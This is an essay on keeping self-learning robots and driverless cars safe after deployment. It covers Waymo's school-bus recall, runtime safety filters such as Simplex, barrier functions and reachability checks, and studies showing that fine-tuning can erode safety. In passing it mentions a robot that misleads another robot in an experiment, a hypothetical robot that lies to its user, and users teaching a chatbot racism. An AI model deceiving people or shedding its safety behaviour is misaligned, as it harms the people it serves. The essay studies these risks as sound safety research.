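Driverless taxis are a test of correcting a whole fleet after deployment. The operator Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them remotely. In December 2025 it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

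The fault came from the combination of a software update and an existing feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, which was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified one of the cars waiting behind a school bus as an obstruction, and the existing feature then moved the car on.

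The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, and a company committee approved a fix on 30 October. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, faster than any workshop could have altered them. Waymo fixed the last car 56 days after the first known case and 18 days after the committee's decision. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

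It is less clear whether the fix worked. Austin's school district, which has cameras on all its buses, had counted 19 violations when it wrote to Waymo in November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to the company. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, puts the count at 24 by mid-January. Violations therefore continued, perhaps less often, but the schools were closed for part of that time. Waymo told The Independent that performance had improved materially since the update (*Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*).

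At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause, an error by the person who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings by federal accident investigators reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

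Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. However, the faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix may cover up to a year, so the rate of incidents could still have fallen. The inquiry has not reached a finding.

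A similar pattern appeared on freeways. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after some failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because cars had again entered construction zones despite the corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

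Waymo's experience partly supports readjustment, because driving on public roads exposed faults that testing had missed and the company could act on them within weeks. But a car whose software was frozen in July 2025 would not have had this school-bus fault. The recall is good evidence that a maker can change a whole fleet quickly, but much weaker evidence that a quick change removes the danger.

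### Bad teachers

A robot that learns from people can learn the wrong things. Santoni de Sio points out that a self-driving car could learn from reckless drivers as well as careful ones, and that people might trick it. He cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft switched off within days because users had taught it to make racist comments. A participant in the 2014 Utrecht workshop had the same worry about care robots.

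The usual reply is that people should supervise what a robot learns. Dey told Nautilus that engineers do not fully control what a robot experiences, and she wants people to supervise its training data. She would train the robot in controlled settings first, then retrain it on experience from the wider world. She expects this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

Physical Intelligence avoided much of the difficulty by using expert operators. Its method labels every human correction as a good movement, even if the second model would have scored it badly. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but the assumption would be risky in a family home. The daughter may be in a hurry and, without meaning any harm, teach the arm to pull her mother up quickly. Her mother may be too polite to complain.

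Checking home lessons is also expensive. If 1,000 robots each make ten hand-overs a day and reviewing each recording takes 30 seconds, the maker needs about 83 hours of review every day, or about ten full-time people. These reviewers would also be watching people at home, such as an older woman in her kitchen. A maker could review only the lessons that change the robot's movements most. This would reduce the cost and the intrusion, but reviewers might miss a small change that matters.

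### Drift

Many small changes, each acceptable on its own, can also add up to behaviour that nobody chose. Physical Intelligence guards against this by starting each retraining from the same original model instead of the latest version, and Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds. They also retrain in batches, so the robot does not change while it is working. A maker who does the same can test each version and go back to an earlier one.

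That reply works well when the maker retrains the robot. It is much weaker for an arm that adjusts itself after every hand-over, because there are no separate versions to compare. It also does not show that each retrained version is as safe as the original, which has to be measured.

The Waymo case shows how much correction depends on somebody noticing the fault, although that fault was not gradual drift of this kind. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case. Later, cameras on Austin's buses independently recorded violations, which gave the school district evidence to dispute the company's claim that it had resolved the problem. A private home has no such outside observer, so if the robot's grip tightens slightly each week, the woman may think her bruises are due to age.

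### The people who go first

Even when correction works, somebody must suffer or risk the mistake that prompts it. Santoni de Sio argues that society should not let makers learn from mistakes on public roads with technology they have not proven safe, however good the final result, just as it would not let companies develop medicines by trial and error on the market.

This risk can fall on bystanders, as it did in the school bus case. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had fixed the software. Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The children crossing the road had not agreed to the risk, and their schools could not stop the cars.

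In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), van de Poel argues that introducing a technology people have little experience with is in effect an experiment on society, and he adapts conditions from medical research to judge it. Among other conditions, the people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. The organisers should contain the hazards, expand gradually, be willing to stop, and exclude or specially protect vulnerable people. By this standard, Waymo did well on monitoring but poorly on giving the people at risk any say.

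Defenders of readjustment can rightly reply that a product whose behaviour is fixed at design time also has first users, and that its maker will learn less from what happens to them. But this doesn't justify exposing more people to risk than necessary. Santoni de Sio suggests special zones, which several Japanese cities have set up. Robots that have passed laboratory tests operate there among people who have received specific information about them. Signs mark the zone, and special insurance may cover unexpected damage.

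Such trials can reduce the harm done in discovering faults, but they can't eliminate it. In early December 2025 Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. According to School Transportation News, two or three more violations followed. Some faults will still appear first in ordinary use, so it matters a great deal whether the people exposed to them can stop the machine. The woman can switch off her robot, but that only helps if she has another way of getting out of her chair.

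## The case for fixed limits around behaviour that can change

An off switch works whatever the robot has learned, but someone has to press it. Some engineers want similar protection that runs all the time. They would let the learned part of the robot change, but pass every action through a safety filter that neither learning nor ordinary users can alter. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can move the machine only while an independent check allows it.

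The check can be much smaller than the software it guards, which makes it easier to test. *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification* (Althoff, Giusti and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of about 50 defects in 1,000 lines of newly written code, ten after thorough testing and one after extreme additional testing. At the lowest rate, a filter of 2,000 lines would still contain about two defects, but engineers can read all 2,000 lines, and nobody can read a foundation model's learned values in the same way.

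### A tested backup that takes over

The Simplex architecture adds a simple, verified backup controller to a more capable one that nobody can fully verify. A monitor watches the system and hands control to the backup before the situation becomes unsafe.

Lui Sha, who developed the idea, explains it with the example of sorting a list (Sha, 2008, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*). Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that may contain errors and a slow one with a proof that it works. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A checker then reads the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if somebody replaces the fast program with a new one or with a person sorting by hand.

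Movement is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes that the monitor check only whether the backup could still control the robot after it carried out the command. The monitor rejects the command if the backup might not be able to, and allows it otherwise. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

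A robot can use a learned skill only where a tested backup would work if the skill failed. Suppose the home robot's backup is to lower the older woman back into her chair, and tests show that this works only while the seat is within 30 centimetres of her. The monitor must then take over before she moves any farther away, even if the learned controller is holding her well. To let the robot walk her to the kitchen, the maker would have to build and test another backup, such as standing firm until she regains her balance.

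Within that range, Simplex offers a strong guarantee, because it holds whatever the learned controller proposes, even after retraining. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup runs in time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. He and his collaborators proposed putting the backup on its own chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it. Updates to the learned model would then leave the backup unchanged. It would also stay unchanged if a repairer fitted stronger motors, which is a problem because the maker tested it with the old ones.

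A takeover can also last too long. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the backup never hands back control, so a single takeover would leave the woman with a robot that only sits her down. Their version retrains the learned controller after a takeover and can return control to it. Their examples include a rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas.

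Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switch. Another school assumes nothing about the backup and has the system compute safe paths as it runs, so that it can always return to the latest one. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) likewise does not require verifying the backup in advance. This saves work before the sale but makes safety depend more on the checks the machine makes while it is moving.

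### A speed limit that depends on distance

Taking control away from the learned controller is abrupt. A filter based on a *control barrier function* instead keeps the learned controller running and changes its commands only as much as safety requires.

The engineer starts by choosing a safety margin h, a number that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the condition that each command must then meet:

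∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here x is the state of the system, u is the command, f(x) is how the state would change without any command, and B(x) is the effect of commands on that change. The left side is therefore the rate at which the margin changes under command u. The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current value, so it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. The filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's output among those that meet this condition. If the robot starts in a safe state and a permitted command always exists, it stays in a safe state.

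For the home robot, let d be the distance between the arm and the nearest part of a person, and m the minimum distance the maker wants to keep. The margin is h = d − m. With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes a simple speed limit:

approach speed ≤ d − m (in metres per second, with distances in metres)

| Distance to the person | Limit with m = 0.3 m | Limit with m = 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|
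| 1.2 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m/s | Must back away at 0.1 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | Must back away at 0.3 m/s |

If the learned controller commands an approach at 0.4 m/s from 0.8 metres away, the filter with m = 0.3 allows it. At 0.5 metres, the filter cuts the same command to 0.2 m/s. An arm that always moves as fast as the rule permits covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance to the 0.3-metre line every second, so it keeps slowing down and never reaches the line.

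The choice of α depends on how hard the arm can brake. Starting from 0.8 metres, an arm that follows this rule has to brake at 0.5 m/s², which is gentle. With α at 5 per second, the arm could approach at 2.5 m/s from the same distance, but it would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², which is greater than the acceleration of a falling object.

People also move. If the woman walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s when it is 0.8 metres away, the arm must retreat at 1.1 m/s to stay within the limit. If it is too slow or has a wall behind it, no permitted command exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues study this conflict between safety conditions and the limits of motors in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026). For certain simple systems, they can calculate in advance where the filter will always find a permitted command, but a home robot with a person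 leaning on it is not one of those systems.

Small disturbances weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger set of states than the intended one. In the example, if the arm drifts towards the person up to 0.1 m/s faster than the filter commands, it can end up 0.2 metres away instead of 0.3. A maker who knows the size of the drift can restore the intended distance by setting m at 0.4.

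The rule also shows how a limit can have a fixed part and an adjustable one. The maker sets a minimum of 0.3 metres for m, and the user can choose a larger value. If the woman finds the arm intimidating, she can choose 0.6 metres, and the filter enforces that distance without anyone retraining the robot. She needs no expertise, because she can't make the arm come closer than the maker's tests allowed.

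This works only where one direction is always safer. More distance from a passing arm is safer in nearly every case, but the force that steadies her can be too weak as well as too strong. The timing of a change also matters. If she raises m to 0.6 while the arm is 0.5 metres away, the robot is immediately outside its new safe set and backs off. This is harmless if the arm is empty, but it could startle her if she was about to take hold of it. A careful maker would apply the new value only once the arm is far enough away.

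### Working out where a person could be

*Reachability analysis* calculates every position a person could reach in the next fraction of a second and keeps the moving robot out of all of them. Althoff and colleagues used it on robot arms that customers assemble from standard modules, an extreme case of change after sale because the owner rebuilds the robot's body. Each module stores data about its own shape, weight and joints, which the assembled arm uses to build a model of itself. A heavier gripper would make an old separation distance wrong, but the new calculation includes the gripper's weight as long as its stored data are right.

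The arm then repeats four steps:

1. It plans the next short stretch of movement.
2. It plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts at the end of that stretch and brings the arm to rest.
3. It calculates all the space that the person's body could occupy before the arm has come to rest.
4. If the arm's whole path stays clear of that space, it carries out the stretch. If not, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that it checked one round earlier.

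Suppose the stretch and the stop together take 0.3 seconds. In that time, a hand that moves at up to 2 m/s could reach any point within 0.6 metres of its current position, so the arm needs that much room. If the arm slows down until it can stop within 0.1 seconds, 0.2 metres is enough. Althoff and colleagues found that, in practice, the arm settles at a safe speed as a person comes closer.

The arm is guaranteed to be at rest before anyone can touch it. It starts at rest and never begins a stretch of movement without a checked way to stop, so each round is safe if the one before it was. If the computer that plans new movements breaks down, the arm can still follow its last checked stop. Predicting where a person could be took about 124 microseconds with one method and 4 with the other, excluding image processing and communication delays, and the researchers found 500 rounds a second practical.

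In a test of the benefit, 30 healthy people aged 22 to 30 assembled a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces lay within the robot's reach. For some participants the arm checked its own movements in this way, and for the others it stopped whenever they entered a fixed zone around it. Each person did the task four times in each of three sessions. The self-checking arm spent 36 per cent less time idle, but the method made no difference to how fast people finished the puzzle. Both versions assumed a top human speed of 2 m/s, so the gain came from using each person's actual position rather than from assuming that people move more slowly.

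The researchers did not rebuild the arm between trials, so the 36 per cent figure does not measure safety after reassembly. In separate experiments, the arm's motion control worked equally well after they changed its modules. To check whether the predictions cover what people do, they compared the predictions with a public database of recorded movements, including construction work and stumbling. Every movement they checked stayed inside the predicted space. When they halved the assumed top speeds and accelerations, some movements fell outside it, which suggests that the original limits were not far too cautious.

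Althoff and colleagues left out sport, dance and acrobatics, and they considered only adults, because factories don't admit children. The evidence therefore doesn't cover a grandchild who throws herself at the arm, both because she is a child and because of how she moves. The proof also covers only people the system can track, and it tracked them by infrared markers, which nobody will wear at home. They say that household service robots could use the method once there is a reliable way to track human poses.

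The method could also save money, because an assessor could certify the checking software once instead of certifying every robot built from the modules. Althoff writes in *Ensuring Flexibility and Safety through Self-Programming Modular Robots* that RobCo, a start-up from his research group, is putting the self-programming modules into practice.

### Tasks that require contact

These limits work best for a robot that should keep away from people. Under the 0.3-metre rule, the home robot's arm would back away with the glass as the woman reached for it. Under Althoff and colleagues' guarantee, the robot could hold the glass still for her to take, but it could not help her to her feet, because that would require moving while touching her.

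The filter therefore needs different limits for different tasks. An arm that passes the woman should keep its distance, an arm that hands her something may touch her gently, and an arm that steadies her must hold firm and not let go suddenly. To apply the right limit, the robot has to recognise which task it is doing, often through learned perception. If the grandchild tugs at the arm and the robot mistakes this for the woman asking for support, it will pull with enough force to lift an adult, and the filter will allow it because that force is within the limit for steadying.

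Zheng and colleagues make the general point that if the robot's picture of the world leaves out a pedestrian, its later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the street. They also note that an instruction such as keeping a safe distance has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context. Adding a second system of the same kind does not necessarily help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) observes that duplicates remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. It builds on the idea of using different algorithms or sensors, and applies Simplex to the robot's perception rather than its movement.

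A maker can avoid some of the difficulty with plain hardware. The robot might use its full supporting force only while the woman squeezes a switch on the handle and a sensor in the chair shows that she has just been sitting there. Engineers can test a switch and a pressure sensor like any other safeguard, and retraining doesn't affect them. However, the maker must think of a signal for each kind of forceful contact before the sale. The daughter could teach the arm a slower or higher way of steadying her mother, but she could not teach it to help her mother out of the bath. This limitation seems worth accepting for forces that can break a bone.

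### Where in the robot safety should sit

Some dangers have little to do with force or distance. A robot can hand over scissors along the same path and at the same speed as a glass. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of handing over a knife, which a purely physical filter cannot recognise as dangerous in its context. The paper distinguishes *action safety*, which concerns physical limits, from *decision safety*, which concerns whether a plan makes sense in the situation. A robot that places a soft toy on a hot stove fails on decision safety, though it may break no physical limit. A third category, *human-centred safety*, concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy.

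Kim and colleagues think that most existing work puts safety in one place and so leaves gaps.

| Where safety sits | How it works | What it misses, according to Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In the model itself | Training with instructions, human feedback or written principles | Nothing outside the model stops an unsafe action when it errs in an unfamiliar situation |
| In a filter on movements | Safety standards, barrier functions, reachability analysis | Harmful plans that stay within physical limits |
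| In a check on plans | A language model or a measure of uncertainty screens each plan | Physical safety while the robot moves; the judging model can also err or fall for a trick |
| In learning what people want | The robot infers intentions and adapts to feedback | A hard limit for when it infers wrongly; people also change their minds and disagree with each other |

The proposed design checks safety at several points. A monitoring layer assesses what the robot perceives, plans and is about to do. A *decision gate* can reject a plan or ask the user what she meant, and an *action gate* can alter or block the movement itself. No command may reach the motors without passing through these gates.

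Their main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. In the combined design, the monitoring layer responds to the risk of a burn by increasing the required distance from the child, for instance from 0.3 metres to 1.0. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. Under the speed limit above, a robot 1.2 metres from the child could approach at up to 0.2 m/s with the hot pan and 0.9 m/s without it.

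The example shows why the two gates should work together. If each applied its own strictest rule, the robot would often be unable to do anything. But Kim and colleagues argue from examples and other people's results, and they report no experiment comparing their design with the alternatives. The gaps in each single approach are a good reason to combine several, but they don't prove that the combination closes those gaps, or that it is necessary, as the title claims. Someone who prefers to train safety into the model could reply that a robot which rarely proposes anything dangerous relies less on every gate. Kim and colleagues could accept this, since they describe the gates as a complement to retraining.

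The decision gate is the weaker of the two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if it uses a foundation model, that model may have learned from much the same data as the model it checks, and may make the same mistakes. They also warn that a large model may take too long to judge a plan, so the action gate has to act cautiously in the meantime. They want engineers to be able to update each part of the guardrail as requirements change, but a decision gate that gets a new model every few months is no longer a fixed limit, and somebody has to test each new version. The action gate is much more likely to stay the same for the robot's whole working life.

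### Checking the adaptation before the robot uses it

A robot can also develop a bad habit without making any forbidden movements. Training that rewards speed, as Physical Intelligence's method does, encourages a robot to move at its speed limit all the time, even though the maker may have chosen that limit as the most that a person could tolerate once.

The European project RoboSAPIENS, which began in January 2024, proposes to check each change in behaviour before the robot adopts it. In *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, Larsen, Ali and colleagues start from an established loop for software that adapts itself. The software monitors the robot, analyses what has changed, plans a response and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge throughout. They add a step called Legitimate between planning and execution.

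One of their planned demonstrations is a robot that takes apart old laptops. If a screw will not come out, the robot looks for the cause and plans a response, such as using another tool or a different force. The Legitimate step tests the plan in simulation, and the robot uses it only if it passes. The robot then records the outcome, which other robots can learn from. Another case is the Norwegian research ship *Gunnerus*, which its owners lengthened by five metres in 2018. The existing model of how the ship moves no longer fits, and the software has to learn a new one from limited data. To collect that data, the ship must sail in zigzags, which is safe only with enough clear water around it. The limits therefore need to cover how the ship learns as well as how it uses the new model.

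Larsen and colleagues add a separate checker between the adapting software and the robot, because the assumptions behind an approved plan may turn out to be false. They put "guarantee" in quotation marks because the robot's picture of its situation will be wrong if its sensors are wrong.

There is still little evidence that the approach works. Larsen and colleagues had few results to report, and *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the project as still in its early phase. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (May 2026) draws on four of the project's robots, but it studies how to identify the uncertainties they face. That work comes before any proof that the new step catches unsafe changes.

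The step is also only as good as its tests. *UAMTERS* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly worked on generating tests for self-adapting robots and have paid little attention to how good those tests are. It proposes planting faults in the software and counting how many the tests detect. If the tests find only 30 of 50 planted faults, passing them is weak evidence that a change is safe. For the home robot, the simulation would also need a model of the woman's body, and using a model from before her hip operation would lead to approval of the wrong kind of support.

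### Harms that no sensor measures

A barrier function needs a number that falls to zero at the edge of what is acceptable. Sensors can supply one for distance, speed and force. Nobody has such a number for how insulting a remark is, and a remark that amuses one person might offend another.

Deception is just as hard to limit in this way. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, the assistant robot misled the other robot by pointing at the wrong button, which it could do from a safe distance. A home robot that falsely tells the woman her daughter has called would not violate any limit on its arms either.

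Instructions can also be ambiguous. Kim and colleagues mention a robot that is told to clean up the living room and throws away things the owner wanted to keep. Such a robot could stay within fixed limits on speed, force and distance from people and still throw away a hospital letter.

A maker can prevent some of these harms with fixed rules about actions. For example, the robot might be required to ask before it throws away any paper, and to report a call only if its log contains one. Such rules are easy to check and stay in force after retraining, but each covers only a situation that somebody anticipated. A language model that checks every plan covers many more situations, but less reliably. The argument for fixed limits is therefore much stronger for where an arm may go than for what a robot may say or throw away.

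### Who sets the adjustable values

A harmless offer of help can still come at the wrong moment. In *Initiation Safety*, Meng and Cruz (2026) argue that a robot needs a separate check before its first social action that is hard to take back, such as a greeting, an uninvited grasp or a step into someone's space. Many robots speak as soon as a person's estimated interest passes a threshold, but looking at a robot is not the same as agreeing to let it start a conversation.

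Their system runs on ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics. It updates a score ten times a second based on the person's gaze, speech, approach and time spent nearby. The robot first makes small, easily reversed moves, turning its head and then its body. The part of the software that controls these moves cannot make it speak. The robot may start speaking only after the person has shown sustained attention and the score has passed a threshold. Whoever deploys the robot sets that threshold with a dial that runs from conservative to bold.

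Meng and Cruz replayed one recorded encounter in a doorway. With a simple threshold, the robot would have spoken after about three seconds, and with their system it would have waited about ten. The replay shows that the mechanism delays the greeting, but not that anybody preferred the delay. They have proposed a user study to test this.

The ban on speaking while the robot tests a person's interest is fixed and the dial between shy and bold is adjustable, just as the 0.3-metre floor is fixed and the woman's own value for m is adjustable. But a maker can't protect her by letting her turn the dial in only one direction, because a bold robot may interrupt her on the phone and a shy one may say nothing as she struggles to get up.

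Meng and Cruz note that someone at home may want early offers of help, while a clinic may need its robot to wait. They want operators to have a setting they can read and can change after an incident, rather than a threshold hidden inside a model. They leave open whether the deployer, the user, the platform or a regulator should choose that setting. A woman using the robot at home knows best when she wants company, but her daughter, who worries about falls, may want the robot to speak up sooner. A company that earns more when people talk to its robots also has a reason to prefer that they speak up sooner. A regulator has no such interest, but it knows nothing about the particular home.

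## Whether later learning preserves the safety built in

Most of a learning robot's behaviour depends on internal values that nobody sets by hand, and further training changes these values. The three views differ on whether that training makes the robot less safe than it was when its maker tested it. Researchers began to measure this on robots in 2025 and 2026.

In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning a language model could weaken its earlier safety training, even when nobody intended it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends that finding to models that also process images. The robot experiments concern *vision-language-action models*, foundation models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

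### New training overwrites old

A model stores all its skills in the same internal numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts them until the model does well on the new examples, and nothing protects skills that those examples don't use. Suppose the home robot's maker trained it to hold a glass until the older woman has a firm grip, and then fine-tunes it on laundry, where it should drop the cloth at once. The robot may start letting go of glasses too early. Engineers call this loss of earlier skills *catastrophic forgetting*.

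Such damage can go unnoticed during training. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers working with a UR5 industrial arm fine-tuned the robot model OpenVLA. Its accuracy on the training data quickly reached 100 per cent. But on check examples that the researchers had validated earlier, its outputs differed markedly from the original model's and depended little on the camera images. The researchers had followed the standard procedure, which did not include checks on separate data during training.

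It is unclear how often later learning makes a robot forget what it learned earlier. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when a model learns from one set of physical-robot demonstrations after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) instead reports that pretrained models forget little. Both papers are about whether robots keep their skills, which does not establish whether they stay safe. For example, a robot could remember how to hand over a glass but forget to wait for the person to grip it before letting go.

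The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training. A maker can store its safety examples and replay them at every update, but the woman's daughter, who teaches the arm at home, has no such collection. The researchers who found severe forgetting also stress that movements must be scaled consistently. A model typically outputs numbers that other software converts into speeds or positions. If an output of 1 meant 10 centimetres per second before an update and 20 afterwards, the arm would move twice as fast even if the model had forgotten nothing.

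### Rewards that leave safety out

Training can also remove safe habits that slow a robot down if the maker rewards it only for finishing a task. According to *VLA-Stem* (2026), reinforcement learning for robot models still mainly optimises task completion, including the method that Physical Intelligence used on laundry and espresso tasks.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this omission. The researchers started with a model that had learned by imitating expert demonstrations and trained it further in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. It received a penalty point each time it broke a safety rule, for instance by touching dangerous equipment or knocking over fragile things nearby.

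Their method sets a limit on the average cost and puts a price, λ, on exceeding it:

training goal = task reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

While the cost is above the limit, the penalty weight λ rises and training pushes the robot towards caution. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls again. Suppose a short cut past a shelf of glasses earns 0.1 points of reward and adds one point of cost. Training encourages the short cut while λ is below 0.1 and discourages it when λ is higher.

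The table gives the average cost per attempt, with the success rate in brackets.

| Training | Find an object | Pick one up | Find and fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.5 (43%) | 10.3 (86%) | 14.0 (14%) |
| Further training on task reward | 12.4 (82%) | 7.1 (91%) | 43.4 (61%) |
| Task reward with a fixed penalty | 4.8 (75%) | 7.5 (92%) | 18.2 (45%) |
| Task reward with the adjustable price | 1.9 (87%) | 0.4 (93%) | 8.1 (64%) |

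Training on task reward alone tripled the safety cost of fetching but slightly reduced that of the other two tasks, so leaving safety out of training doesn't always make a robot more dangerous. Much of the increase in fetching seems to have come from attempting more of the task, and may not reflect the loss of a careful habit. The imitation-only model rarely managed to fetch anything, whereas two other imitation-only models that received extra information about the target succeeded in 56 and 60 per cent of attempts and incurred costs of about 27 and 40.

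The adjustable penalty clearly worked better than the alternatives. It reduced safety violations by about 84 per cent on average compared with task reward alone, and success rates rose slightly. In extreme cases where the robot could not complete its task, violations averaged 2.20 instead of 71.68, according to the *SafeVLA* project page. All these figures come from simulation, and eight violations per fetch would still be too many in a kitchen.

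*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that a limit on the average safety cost still permits individual violations. Its method trains a second model to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training focuses on the task while the robot can, and switches to recovery when it is close to losing that ability. The paper reports a 57 per cent lower safety cost on average across five benchmarks. But the estimate is learned, so it does not provide the kind of guarantee that a verified backup does.

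### More skill, more opportunity for harm

A robot can be harmless because it is clumsy, and training removes that protection. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that require the same movement but have different consequences. For example, putting a power bank on a tray is safe, but putting it on a cooktop could start a fire. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks and then gave them both safe and dangerous instructions.

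As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous ones. In simulation, a model called π0 eventually completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones. When it failed at a dangerous task, it often had not refused to do it. In 61 per cent of dangerous attempts it reached the point where harm was imminent, and sometimes it failed after that only because it lost its grip.

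The same thing happened with a physical arm, a Franka Panda, tested on five groups of tasks with 100 trials per instruction. The arm completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. In the worst group, where a soft mannequin stood in for a baby, it completed the dangerous hand-over 82 times out of 100.

Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of examples in which the robot starts a dangerous task and withdraws. With these, the physical arm completed only two of 500 dangerous attempts, and its success on safe tasks stayed about the same. The result shows that the choice of examples matters a great deal, but it compares two ways of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the original model would have refused. If the daughter teaches the home robot to fetch scissors, her lesson gives it no example of what to do when the visiting grandchild asks for them.

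Training on safe examples can still increase the total number of accidents. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on 40 safe demonstrations for each of 200 simulated household tasks. Software checked every run for violations such as spills, collisions and steps in the wrong order.

| Model | Runs with a violation before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.3% | 17.5% |
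| π0 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 16.8% | 37.3% |

The overall violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot engages with the objects, multiplied by the share of those runs with a violation. For π0.5 this was 0.41 × 0.54, or about 22 per cent, before fine-tuning, and 0.84 × 0.21, or about 18 per cent, afterwards. All three models had violations in a smaller share of the runs in which they engaged, but two of them engaged so much more often that their overall rate rose. Neither rate is enough by itself, since a robot that does nothing commits no violations but also leaves the woman to get out of her chair.

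### Situations unlike the tests

A safe behaviour can also fail without any change to the model. The first version of *SafeVLA* reports that altering the colours in its simulated homes raised the average cost of fetching, a measure of unsafe behaviour, from about 9 to 15. Changing the lighting or materials made little difference. In Peng and colleagues' tests, rewording the instruction eliminated nearly all of SmolVLA's safe successes, while π0.5 did worst when the background or the target's appearance changed. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models learn what safe movements look like in familiar scenes, rather than responding to the hazard itself.

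Stopping the robot from learning doesn't protect against this, because the woman may still repaint her kitchen. But learning makes the problem worse in one respect, because a robot that has learned to open doors can enter the bathroom, where its maker may never have tested it.

### Rules in ordinary language

One proposed remedy is a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language that a model uses when it judges an instruction. Because the rules are written down, training cannot overwrite them. Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents such constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark. Each example in the benchmark describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and the model judges whether an instruction is desirable. The paper compares the model's judgements with people's and examines how much a constitution helps. It also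 studies automatic amendments to the rules and the trade-off between specific and universal rules.

Retraining may change how a model interprets its constitution, even if the text stays the same. A maker could check for this by running the ASIMOV benchmark before and after each update. The comparison might show, for example, that a robot no longer objects to mixing cleaning products. The benchmark does not involve movement, so it would not detect a robot that judges an instruction correctly but then knocks over a kettle.

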